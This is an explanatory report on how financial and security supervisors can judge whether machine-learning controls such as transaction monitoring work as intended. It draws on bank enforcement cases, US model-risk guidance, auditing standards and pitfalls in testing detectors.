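# What evidence a supervisor should accept that an AI control works as intended

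## What an AI control is and what "works as intended" claims

An AI control is a machine-learning system that a firm relies on to prevent or detect a security or compliance failure. Banks use AI controls to flag possible money laundering and to screen payments against sanctions lists. Security teams use them to find malware in files and weapons in bags, and AI companies use them to block misuse of their own models. (The term also has an unrelated meaning, research on containing AI systems that their developers do not trust.) A supervisor is an authority that judges whether a firm's controls are adequate, or an examiner acting for that authority. Supervisors seldom build or run the controls they judge, and most of what they know about a control comes from the firm or the company that sold it. To judge whether a control works as intended, they have to answer several separate questions.

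Metro Bank, a British retail bank, switched on an automated system for monitoring customer transactions on 6 June 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, later fined the bank over it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro explains what went wrong. The system accepted a transaction only if it already held the account's record. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the new record carried a date stamp one day after the processing day, but the code that collected records looked for a stamp one day before the processing day, so it did not collect the new record. The monitoring system then rejected that day's transactions and every later one on the account until the record was updated. It had no way to load the missed transactions later.

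Metro found the error on 17 April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking records. It told the FCA on 29 May and applied a fix on 21 July. By then the error had affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions. Including records rejected for other reasons, at least 60,483,951 transactions, about 6% of all transactions, went unmonitored between June 2016 and December 2020. They were worth more than £51 billion. The FCA fined Metro £16,675,200, after a 30% discount for settling.

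Before the launch, IT staff expected rejected records to be a problem. In 2017 employees raised this with a senior member of the bank's financial crime steering group. The group agreed to a review in January 2018, then deleted the action from its final minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". An internal report that April noted that nobody compared the records in the source systems with those in the monitoring system, so a record that failed to extract "may fail silently". A risk board ranked the issue among its top five risks, but stopped tracking it in August 2018 because the junior employee who had the task was moving to another team. Metro did not begin a daily count of records sent against records received until 17 December 2020, four and a half years after launch.

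When the FCA announced Metro's fine, it wrote that the system "did not work as intended". The system ran on screening rules, and nothing in the notice suggests a learned model. The distinction hardly matters here, because the fault arose before the detection stage. The best machine-learning model available, put in the same place, would have missed the same transactions and still passed every test run on the data it did receive.

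### Who decides, and on whose evidence

The firm runs the control and is responsible for it, even if it bought the control from a vendor. The vendor often knows things about the control's training and testing that the firm does not. Auditors, employed by the firm or hired from outside, check the control and write reports. The supervisor reads what all of them produce. *Big data and artificial intelligence*, a set of principles from the German financial supervisor BaFin, makes senior management responsible for significant business decisions even when they rest on algorithms, and for managing any service provider involved.

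A supervisor's sign-off is its approval of a control or its decision not to object to one, with or without conditions. Formal approval is less common than outsiders tend to assume. BaFin (2020) says it has no legal basis for approving algorithms in general and could not feasibly review them on a large scale. Approving an algorithm alone would also mean little, because an algorithm that suits one context may give useless results in another. Where the risk seems to warrant it, BaFin instead examines the whole decision process, from the data to the use of the results, and objects if it finds fault. The main exceptions, which do need approval, are models that directly affect a firm's resilience, such as those banks use to calculate the capital they must hold. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) goes further in one respect, saying that a bank's non-compliance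 with the OCC's guidance on model risk will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank, an app-based British bank, shows what objecting looks like in practice. The FCA reviewed financial-crime controls at six such banks and wrote to Starling in March 2021 with wide-ranging concerns. In May it required the bank to appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert, to test its transaction monitoring. In September it imposed a restriction on opening accounts for high-risk customers, which Starling had applied for at the FCA's request. Despite this scrutiny, it was Starling itself that discovered, in January 2023, that its sanctions screening had since 2017 compared customers with only a fraction of the names on the official list.

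### The numbers behind a detection claim

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 200 are money laundering. The model raises 5,000 alerts and catches 160 of the 200. These proportions make the usual measures easy to compare.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 4,840 | 994,960 | 999,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

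The detection rate is the share of true cases that the control flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 4,840 out of 999,800, or about 0.48%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 160 out of 5,000, or 3.2%. An investigator who opens an alert will find a harmless payment about 97 times in 100, even though the control flags fewer than one harmless payment in 200. This is because harmless payments outnumber laundering by about 5,000 to one, so even this low false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

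The same imbalance makes accuracy, the share of all payments classified correctly, a misleading measure. The model classifies 995,120 of 1,000,000 payments correctly, so its accuracy is 99.5%, but a model that never raised an alert would score 99.98%. Picking 5,000 payments at random would catch about one laundering payment a month instead of 160, yet its accuracy would be 99.48%, which also rounds to 99.5%. A supervisor who hears that a control is "99.5% accurate" at finding something rare therefore learns almost nothing about whether it finds it.

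Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the true cases are. In a test on 1,000 laundering payments and 1,000 harmless ones, the same model, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, flags 800 of the first group and about five of the second, for a precision of 99.4%. A vendor could report that figure in good faith, but the model's precision falls to 3.2% in the bank, where laundering is much rarer.

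A real bank, moreover, does not have the full table. Its investigators review the 5,000 alerts and judge which are suspicious, so the bank can estimate precision from its ordinary records. But nobody examined the 995,000 other payments, which include the 40 that the control missed. The bank therefore cannot estimate the detection rate, the figure a supervisor most wants, from the alerts alone and needs evidence from another source.

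### Seven claims in one phrase

Even a trustworthy detection rate would establish only part of the claim that the bank's model works as intended. That claim includes all of the following.

1. *The purpose is right.* The bank has pointed the control at the failures that matter, across all the business where they can happen. TD Bank did not: according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the American bank intentionally left domestic clearing-house payments, most cheques and numerous other transaction types out of its automated monitoring. As a result 92% of its transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. No fault in the monitoring software need have been involved.

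2. *All inputs arrive.* Metro is the plain case, and the inputs include reference data such as Starling's sanctions list. Partial failures are harder to spot. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) describes configuration faults at a crypto firm that left 30.4 million transactions, about 31% of those in the period, not properly monitored. The cause, as the firm gave it in Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025), was three coding errors that kept five of the system's 21 scenarios from screening everything. The other 16 carried on.

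3. *The control detects true cases.* Given the payments it receives, it flags enough of the laundering, at a number of alerts that the bank can handle.

4. *Performance holds for this population.* The 80% applies to this bank's customers and payments, and not merely to the data on which the vendor measured it. A model tuned on salaried retail customers may do much worse on small exporters.

5. *Performance holds against opponents.* Launderers are adaptive opponents, people who study a control and change their behaviour to get past it. If they notice that payments from new accounts go through unchallenged, they will open new accounts. When a monitoring system fails, said Colm Kincaid, a deputy governor at the Central Bank of Ireland, it creates an opening, and "criminals will take that opportunity".

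6. *Performance holds over time.* Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its inbound cross-border payments rose from 385 a year to over a million. A test result from the start of that period would describe a bank that no longer existed.

7. *Someone acts on the alerts.* The FCA found in its review of app-based banks that some gave inconsistent or inadequate reasons for dismissing alerts. An alert that an overworked investigator closes in error protects nobody.

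Shortfalls in several of these claims compound. Suppose that 6% of payments never reach the example bank's model, as at Metro, and that laundering is spread evenly across all payments. Of 200 laundering payments, 188 reach the model, which flags 80% of them, about 150. If investigators wrongly dismiss a quarter of these true alerts, about 113 remain, so the bank acts on 56% of the laundering. If half of the laundering instead runs through accounts whose payments never reach the model, that figure falls to 30%. In both cases, a test of the model on the payments it receives would correctly show that it flags 80% of the laundering among them.

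### Design and operation

Auditors have long separated two ways a control can fall short. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when operated as described, and operating effectiveness if it actually ran as described over a stated period. The distinction is central to *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that American auditors use to examine companies' controls over financial reporting. TD Bank's exclusions were a failure of design, while a bank that switched off a sound model for a week to clear a backlog would have a failure of operation.

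Whether Metro's system operated as designed depends on which document counts as the design. The bank's written requirements included real-time monitoring of all retail and commercial transactions, and measured against them, the system failed in operation from its first day. But the code that collected the account records did exactly what its programmers had written, every time it ran. An auditor who took the code or its technical specification as the design would have found a control operating perfectly. A supervisor therefore needs to know which document is being used as the design before accepting a statement that a control "operates as designed". Under the PCAOB standard, an automated control is generally expected to carry less risk than one performed by a person, provided that the surrounding IT controls are effective. Automation removes lapses of attention, but it also repeats a mistake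 the same way every time, so no day's results look unusual enough for anyone to notice.

Information security guidance adds a third element, the outcome, to the two-way split. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-53A), assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), in a page updated in September 2026, still uses the same words. A lock or password rule that meets the first two conditions will usually meet the third, but the same can't be assumed of a learned model. The example bank could install its model correctly, feed it every payment and leave it untouched for a year, and the detection rate could still fall because launderers had changed their habits.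 The bank's records of operation would show no fault. The outcome therefore has to be checked separately, and firms usually have less evidence for it than for the other two conditions.

Documents mostly provide evidence about a control's design. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) built a tool that compares organisations' written security policies with 1,007 NIST controls. They caution that a policy may describe a practice well without showing that anyone has put it into effect. Staff may also follow a sound practice that nobody has written down.

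### What makes something evidence

Firms can give a supervisor almost unlimited material about a control. This material counts as evidence that the control works to the extent that it would look different if the control were failing.

The test can be applied to what Metro could have shown an examiner in 2018. The bank had a working system that produced alerts, along with policies, committees and minutes. It also filed suspicious activity reports, the notices by which banks alert the authorities, including 1,403 about the affected customers before it later reviewed them. All of this would have looked much the same whether or not millions of transactions were missing. A comparison of records sent with records received would have looked quite different if transactions were missing, but Metro had not made one.

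Some evidence did differ depending on whether the system worked, but it was too noisy to use. The system put rejected records into folders, and the number of transaction records among them fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019, the month of the fix, to 438 in August. The bank could not see this drop at the time because the folders also filled up each day with internal bookkeeping entries that needed no monitoring. Metro did not remove those entries from the feed until 14 December 2020. Estimates of the share of transactions rejected also disagreed. One staff report put it at 10.8% for March 2018, another paper from the same weeks at about 26%, and an outside consultancy in March 2019 at about 20%.

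*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reaches much the same requirement by considering the overseer's position. It argues that oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and that auditing logs for past errors helps only if the audit can identify what happened. Metro's review of the transactions it had missed supports this argument. The bank began the review in 2019, and it raised 10,162 alerts. An audit then found a coding error in the review, and the corrected version raised another 4,946 alerts.

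The test also explains why auditors rank some kinds of evidence above others. The PCAOB ranks ways of checking a control by the evidence they ordinarily yield, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again independently. It holds that asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Staff who believe that a control works will say so whether or not they are right, while an independent re-run on the bank's source data gives a different result if something is missing. The value of evidence still depends on the claim it is meant to support, because a re-run of the model on only the data that reached it would again leave Metro's fault hidden.

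On this view, warnings from staff deserve more weight than Metro gave them. Employees who handle rejected records are much more likely to complain about unmonitored customers when such customers exist. The steering group set the complaint aside as unsubstantiated, although nobody had substantiated the belief that the transactions were arriving either. Under the PCAOB standard, by contrast, concluding that a control is not operating effectively generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. This asymmetry has a limit, because the standard also allows that an effective control may sometimes deviate. The example model misses 40 laundering payments in a normal month, so one missed payment doesn't prove that the control has failed, but a whole class of payments that never arrives does.

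### The price of each mistake

A supervisor can accept a control that fails or refuse one that works, and the first mistake is more visible. The Department of Justice found that TD Bank's failures enabled three money-laundering networks to move more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and the bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. Delay also does damage. Coinbase Europe took almost three years to finish monitoring the transactions it had missed, and then filed 2,708 reports of suspected crimes, including drug trafficking, ransomware and child sexual exploitation. Metro's late review produced 153 further reports, and the FCA noted that Starling has since reported multiple potential breaches of sanctions. It often remains unknown whether a given report concerned a real crime, as Coinbase stressed about €13 million of its suspicious transactions. But a supervisor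 does not need to wait for proof of harm. Auditors don't wait for it either, because under the PCAOB standard the severity of a weakness depends on what it could reasonably let through.

Refusing a good control also does harm, though nobody publishes a notice about it. Suppose the example bank's old rules catch 90 laundering payments a month and the new model would catch 160. Every month of refusal then lets 70 more through. BaFin made a similar argument for its own restraint in 2020, when it warned that extensive approval procedures could stifle innovation and said that algorithms should not have to meet stricter standards than comparable work by people.

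A supervisor's objection can also fail for lack of evidence. The Dutch central bank, DNB, took measures against the online bank bunq, which used AI in its customer checks and transaction monitoring. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB held that these methods did not amount to adequate compliance. In October 2022 the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law ruled on DNB's 2019 instruction to the bank. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* reports that the court accepted bunq's way of establishing the purpose of a customer relationship. In its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), DNB acknowledged that several of its findings had lacked substantiation, but pointed out that others had stood, including failures to investigate where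 customers' money came from.

A supervisor can also accept a control with conditions, which can limit the harm while better evidence comes in. The restriction on Starling was one such condition, meant to keep high-risk customers out until the bank had improved its controls. But a condition is itself a control, so the same questions apply to it. Starling had no formal programme to monitor whether it was complying with the restriction, and between September 2021 and November 2023 it opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers it had agreed to turn away.

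## How supervisors validate models and controls today

In model validation, people able to challenge a model's developers check that the model performs as expected and establish its limits. Banks have done this for longer than most other users of AI controls, at first mainly for models that price loans, value assets or calculate capital. American regulators set out a standard method in guidance issued in 2011, which they replaced on 17 April 2026 with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. It keeps the three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. All three apply to an anti-money-laundering control, but some fit it much better than others.

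### The three parts, applied to a payment model

Validators assess conceptual soundness by asking whether a model's design suits its purpose. They examine the developers' assumptions, choice of data and development tests. The choice of data may matter most for the example bank's model, which catches 160 of 200 laundering payments a month. Banks often train such models on past investigations, so a payment counts as laundering only if an earlier system flagged it and an investigator found it suspicious.

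The bank's old rules caught only 90 of the 200 laundering payments, so its records label the other 110 as harmless. A new model that copied the old rules would score a detection rate of 100% against those records while catching 45% of the laundering. The bank's actual model catches 160 of the 200, but if only 80 of these are among the recorded 90, it scores 89%, lower than the worse model. More testing on the same records would not reveal the problem, but a validator could find it in an afternoon by asking where the labels came from.

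Validators of a loan-loss model can also check its economic reasoning, but a learned payment model may rest on patterns across hundreds of inputs, with no such theory to check. The agencies accept that interpretability measures, or benchmarking against other models, may be more practical in such cases. Interpretability measures try to show what drives a model's outputs, though they can mislead. Benchmarking means running a second model on the same data and studying the disagreements. At the example bank, the old rules catch ten laundering payments that the new model misses, so the validators have ten failures to study. The two systems together catch 170 and both miss the remaining 30, so comparing them doesn't help validators find those. A benchmark built in the same way as the new model would probably expose fewer of its failures, because similar models tend to miss similar cases.

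Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. It suits lending well because the bank learns whether each borrower repays. Banks seldom find out about laundering they miss, so the example bank has outcomes only for its alerts, and those are usually investigators' opinions. It could check a random sample of unflagged payments, but only 40 of the 995,000 are missed cases, so investigators would have to review about 25,000 to expect to find one. A bank can therefore do this part of validation conscientiously and still produce only a figure for precision. If a validation report rates outcomes analysis "satisfactory", the supervisor still has to ask which outcomes the bank compared.

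Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model keeps performing as products, customers and markets change. If the example model's alerts fell from 5,000 a month to 3,500, someone would have to investigate, because the cause might be less laundering, a change in launderers' habits or a broken data feed.

The 2011 guidance was more explicit about broken data feeds than SR 26-2 is. Its discussion of process verification called for checks that a model's data inputs remained accurate and complete. Metro Bank lacked this check. SR 26-2's passage on ongoing monitoring mentions changes in "data relevance" but has no equivalent check for completeness, although the agencies mention data quality when they discuss testing during development. A bank can still check for completeness, but an examiner who wants to insist on it has less text to cite.

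### Effective challenge

Since 2011 American regulators have used the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2 those people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

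The Metro case shows why influence should be part of the definition. Employees correctly raised concerns about the rejected records, but they could not make the bank act.

A supervisor can check whether validators' challenge is effective by looking at what happened after they objected. Suppose the example bank's validators report that the training labels leave out laundering that the old rules missed. If their challenge is effective, the file should show a later launch, a change to the training data or a limit on how the bank uses the model. It might instead show that a senior manager overruled them and why, which is less reassuring, but the supervisor can question the reasons. If a validation team has not delayed or changed any model in five years, probably nobody at the bank has to act on its objections, though the developers may have been unusually good.

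Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. These might include caps on the model's use or closer monitoring. The example bank could run the old rules alongside the new model until validation finishes, though it would then have more alerts to review.

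### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011, and the Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on how its principles could apply to anti-money-laundering compliance systems, and stressed that banks had flexibility in applying them. The new guidance replaced both documents, so American examiners no longer have a model-risk document written specifically for anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew the OCC's model-risk handbook for examiners and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

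Under SR 26-2, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, the agencies may still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Federal law separately requires banks to run an anti-money-laundering programme that includes independent testing. An examiner therefore could not criticise the example bank simply for departing from the guidance on validation, but could criticise it by showing that the unvalidated model left the bank without an adequate programme.

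The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method and excluded rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Rule-based monitoring systems like those at Metro and Coinbase Europe would probably fall outside the definition. Excluding them makes some sense if the worry is mathematics that nobody understands, but the failures at both firms were ordinary coding errors in systems whose logic anyone could have read.

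SR 26-2 notes that banks generally treat models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than other models. By that standard, a model that detects money laundering deserves close scrutiny even if it contributes nothing to profit. But SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse *financial* consequences. When the model misses a laundered payment, most of the harm falls on people outside the bank, and the bank may lose nothing unless a regulator fines it.

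SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models.

That boundary can divide a single control. Suppose the example bank adds a language model that reads all 5,000 alerts and closes those it judges harmless. The guidance covers the model that raises the alerts but not the one that closes them. If the language model wrongly closes a quarter of the 160 true alerts, it misses 40 cases, as many as the first model did. A validation that strictly follows the guidance would examine only half of the 80 missed cases.

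In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, and on generative and agentic AI in particular. It is unclear whether they have done so. Press coverage in November of the OCC's next step, a framework for its own examiners, does not mention the request.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. After a presidential executive order, the OCC adopted the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. The term includes ordinary fraud-detection software as well as more advanced systems. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

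The OCC's framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance pillar is the most relevant to a supervisor assessing evidence. It is meant to provide evidence that controls over an AI system "continue to operate effectively", and it covers testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge. The range, rigour and frequency of testing may depend on how much is at stake, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

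The OCC is mostly referring here to controls *over* an AI system, such as limits on what an agent may do or a person's power to stop it. An AI control is itself meant to prevent a failure, so a supervisor needs evidence both that the controls over it work and that it prevents that failure. At the example bank, access restrictions and a change log could show that nobody had tampered with the language model that closes alerts, but not how many true alerts it closes.

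The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank's classification may depend on the consequences of failure, how far people have delegated decisions to the system, and how closely they oversee it. Technical sophistication need not count, and in the OCC's example a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible and what permissions the system has.

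This approach suits AI controls well. The example bank's language model would belong in a higher tier if it closed alerts on its own than if it only summarised them for investigators, who would still decide each case. If it closes alerts itself, people may never notice its mistakes, and a payment that has left the country is hard to recover. The OCC would also have banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is sensible for a control when only one payment in 5,000 is a true case.

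The framework is not binding, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such nonbinding guidance.

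### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), but the OCC's documents do not address these agencies. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI Supervisory Framework with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. It also covers the generative systems that federal model-risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

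A shared list of questions may matter more to a small bank than SR 26-2, which the federal agencies aimed mainly at banks above $30 billion. A small bank is also more likely to buy its anti-money-laundering model than build it, so its staff may struggle to answer technical questions. With the list, they at least know what to find out from the vendor before an examiner arrives. But the answers and documents are still mostly the bank's own account of its control. To find out whether payments are missing, a state examiner has to compare records, as at any other bank.

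### Flexibility or a missing standard

The agencies argue for flexibility because a practice that works at one bank may be useless at another with different risks. They say that fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback led them to a more tailored approach. The OCC had already moved in this direction in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Flexibility is reasonable for a model that sorts a bank's internal mail, for example. There is also some case for it with AI controls, because a detailed standard written in 2011 could not have anticipated language models, and a bank that fears criticism for departing from the standard may keep a worse system.

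Critics mostly accept that the old framework fitted new systems badly. The American Banker article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators were right to stop applying it rigidly to language models, but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems, and the bank will have no agreed way to answer. The article also points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labelled guidance. Banks can therefore feel bound by a document that disclaims any binding force.

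The OCC's November framework partly addresses this criticism by giving banks an idea of what examiners will ask, but it does not set a standard for the answers. SR 26-2 specifies no detection rate, sample size or maximum age for a test result, and neither did SR 11-7. The critics are right that banks lack a standard for generative systems, but the older standard was about process. A bank could fully meet it with a poor detector, as long as its validators had documented how poorly the detector performed.

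State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Under one such policy, the OCC will now issue a "matter requiring attention" (an examiner's formal notice that a bank must correct something) only where the bank's conduct meets a listed standard, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners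 already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

Harker's point holds best where examiners are enforcing a binding law, as they are for money laundering. Even there, the new policies shift work to the examiner, who may first have to show what a missing validation led to. Under the older practice, an examiner could treat the missing validation as a shortcoming in itself and leave the bank to explain it.

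### Other countries

Several other authorities ask for more, at least in their written policies. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks approved to calculate capital using their own models. The principles require independent validation and a named senior manager responsible for the framework. The regulator also asks these banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The principles do not formally apply to banks without that approval, including many small ones.

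Canada's banking supervisor has gone furthest towards a single standard. Its guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions and expressly includes machine learning in its definition of a model. Singapore's central bank instead proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents.

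The European Union's rules are spread across several laws. The AI Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets strict requirements for them, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more relevant. It permits banks to use AI in decisions about customers, but requires meaningful human involvement when a bank refuses a customer or ends the relationship. This requirement protects customers from false alarms, but gives a supervisor no evidence about launderers the system never flagged.

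### How auditors rank evidence

None of these regimes specifies how much weight an examiner should give an interview compared with a log file, but the auditing standard AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest. Although the standard does not apply to most money-laundering controls, its ranking is useful to anyone who has to judge a control from outside. The four kinds of test might look like this at the example bank.

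| Test | What an examiner might do at the example bank | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of compliance whether the model screens all payments | The head of compliance may be mistaken |
| Observation | Watch an investigator work through several alerts | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read the alert files and system logs for a month | The logs may omit payments that never arrived |
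| Reperformance | Run the model again on a month of payments from the bank's source records, and compare the alerts | The model may miss the same laundering again |

The ranking of reperformance in the last row needs care, because reperformance is strong evidence only that a control ran as its designers described. If the new run produces the same 5,000 alerts as the original, the bank did feed the model all its payments and did not alter the results. But the new run also misses the same 40 laundering payments. An auditor checking an ordinary accounting control, such as one that matches invoices to orders, can usually work out the right answers independently and see any mistakes. Nobody has the right answers for a payment model, so the detection rate remains unknown even if the two runs match perfectly.

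Another part of AS 2201 is poorly suited to learned models. An auditor who has tested an automated control once may rely on that result without repeating the full test, provided the auditor verifies that the program has not changed and that the surrounding IT controls are effective. This works for software that calculates interest, because the arithmetic stays the same from year to year, but the detection rate of a money-laundering model can fall even if its program has not changed. An unchanged version number is therefore not proof that such a model still performs as well as it did when it was tested.

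Auditors also use walkthroughs, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin through every system that handles it. For a monitoring control, this takes little work and is informative, provided that the examiner chooses awkward cases. At Metro, a walkthrough would have found the fault if it had followed a payment made on the day the account opened, but not if it had followed an established customer's card payment.

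### Who has to prove what: the bunq case

The bank bunq and the Dutch central bank, DNB, disagreed about evidence, and neither gave way. bunq relied on data analysis and AI for much of its customer checking, while other banks asked customers more questions at the start.

Dutch law requires a bank to understand the purpose of a customer relationship and to monitor transactions, but leaves much of the method to the bank. DNB therefore had to show that bunq's method did not achieve what the law required. In 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that DNB had not proved the AI-based screening unlawful, though other findings against the bank stood.

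The tribunal ruled that the supervisor had not proved bunq's system inadequate, which is different from finding that the system worked well. Nobody produced a detection rate, so the case did not establish how much laundering the system catches. The ruling is strong authority against objecting to a method because it is unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence that the method works, and a vendor who cites it as proof that AI screening is effective has misread it.

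Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than how good the model is. Suppose a supervisor objects to the example bank's new model because it misses the ten laundering payments that only the old rules catch. The bank can reply that the model catches 80 that the rules miss. The objection then fails if the supervisor has to prove that the model is worse than the rules. But if the bank has to prove that the model is adequate, it must also account for the 30 laundering payments that neither system catches, which it probably doesn't know about.

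In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million because in 2021 and 2022 the bank had not adequately investigated signs of possible money laundering among its customers. This did not reverse the tribunal's ruling, which concerned an earlier instruction and, in the part that bunq won, the choice of method. The fine concerned what the bank did once it had reason for suspicion. DNB could establish that from customer files, without proving anything about the detection rate of bunq's models.

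## Behavioural tests and how much a clean result proves

A behavioural test measures only a system's outputs on chosen inputs. To test a malware detector, for example, someone collects harmful and harmless files, runs the detector on them and counts its mistakes. The tester does not need to know how the detector works, so a bank can test a model even if the vendor keeps its internals secret.

A test covers cases that somebody chose in the past, but a supervisor has to judge how the control will handle cases that haven't arrived yet. Suppose the example bank's model flags 40 out of 50 known laundering payments. The bank can conclude that the model will catch about 80% of laundering in live use only if all of these premises hold:

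1. The test cases resemble the live cases.
2. The labels, which record whether each test case really is laundering, are right.
3. The sample is large enough.
4. The tested system is the one the bank will run.
5. The system behaves the same way in a test as in live use.

A test report can state the sample size in one line, but the other premises take more work to check, and each has failed in practice.

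### Whether the test cases resemble live ones

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found that two common flaws in test design inflate the published results of detectors for malicious Android apps. Some of these detectors had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate) of up to 0.99 out of 1, which made the problem look nearly solved. The study tested three of them on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years.

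One flaw in a test is a larger share of harmful cases than occurs in real use, which inflates precision and therefore F1. The example bank's model has an F1 of 0.89 on an evenly balanced test set but 0.06 on the bank's real payments.

The other flaw is that randomly splitting three years of apps lets the detector train on some that appeared after the ones in its test, which no detector in live use can do. At the bank, a random split of a year's payments would put some cases of a scheme that launderers invented in June into the training data and the rest into the test. The model would seem good at catching new schemes when it had already seen this one. A fairer test would train the model on payments up to the end of May and test it on those from June onwards. A supervisor can check this by asking for the dates of the last training case and the first test case. The longer version of the study,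 *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady.

Arp and colleagues looked for such problems across security research in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which lists ten pitfalls, including inaccurate labels, laboratory-only testing and neglect of how rare true cases are. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, still advises researchers that a week is better spent reading the list than tuning further.

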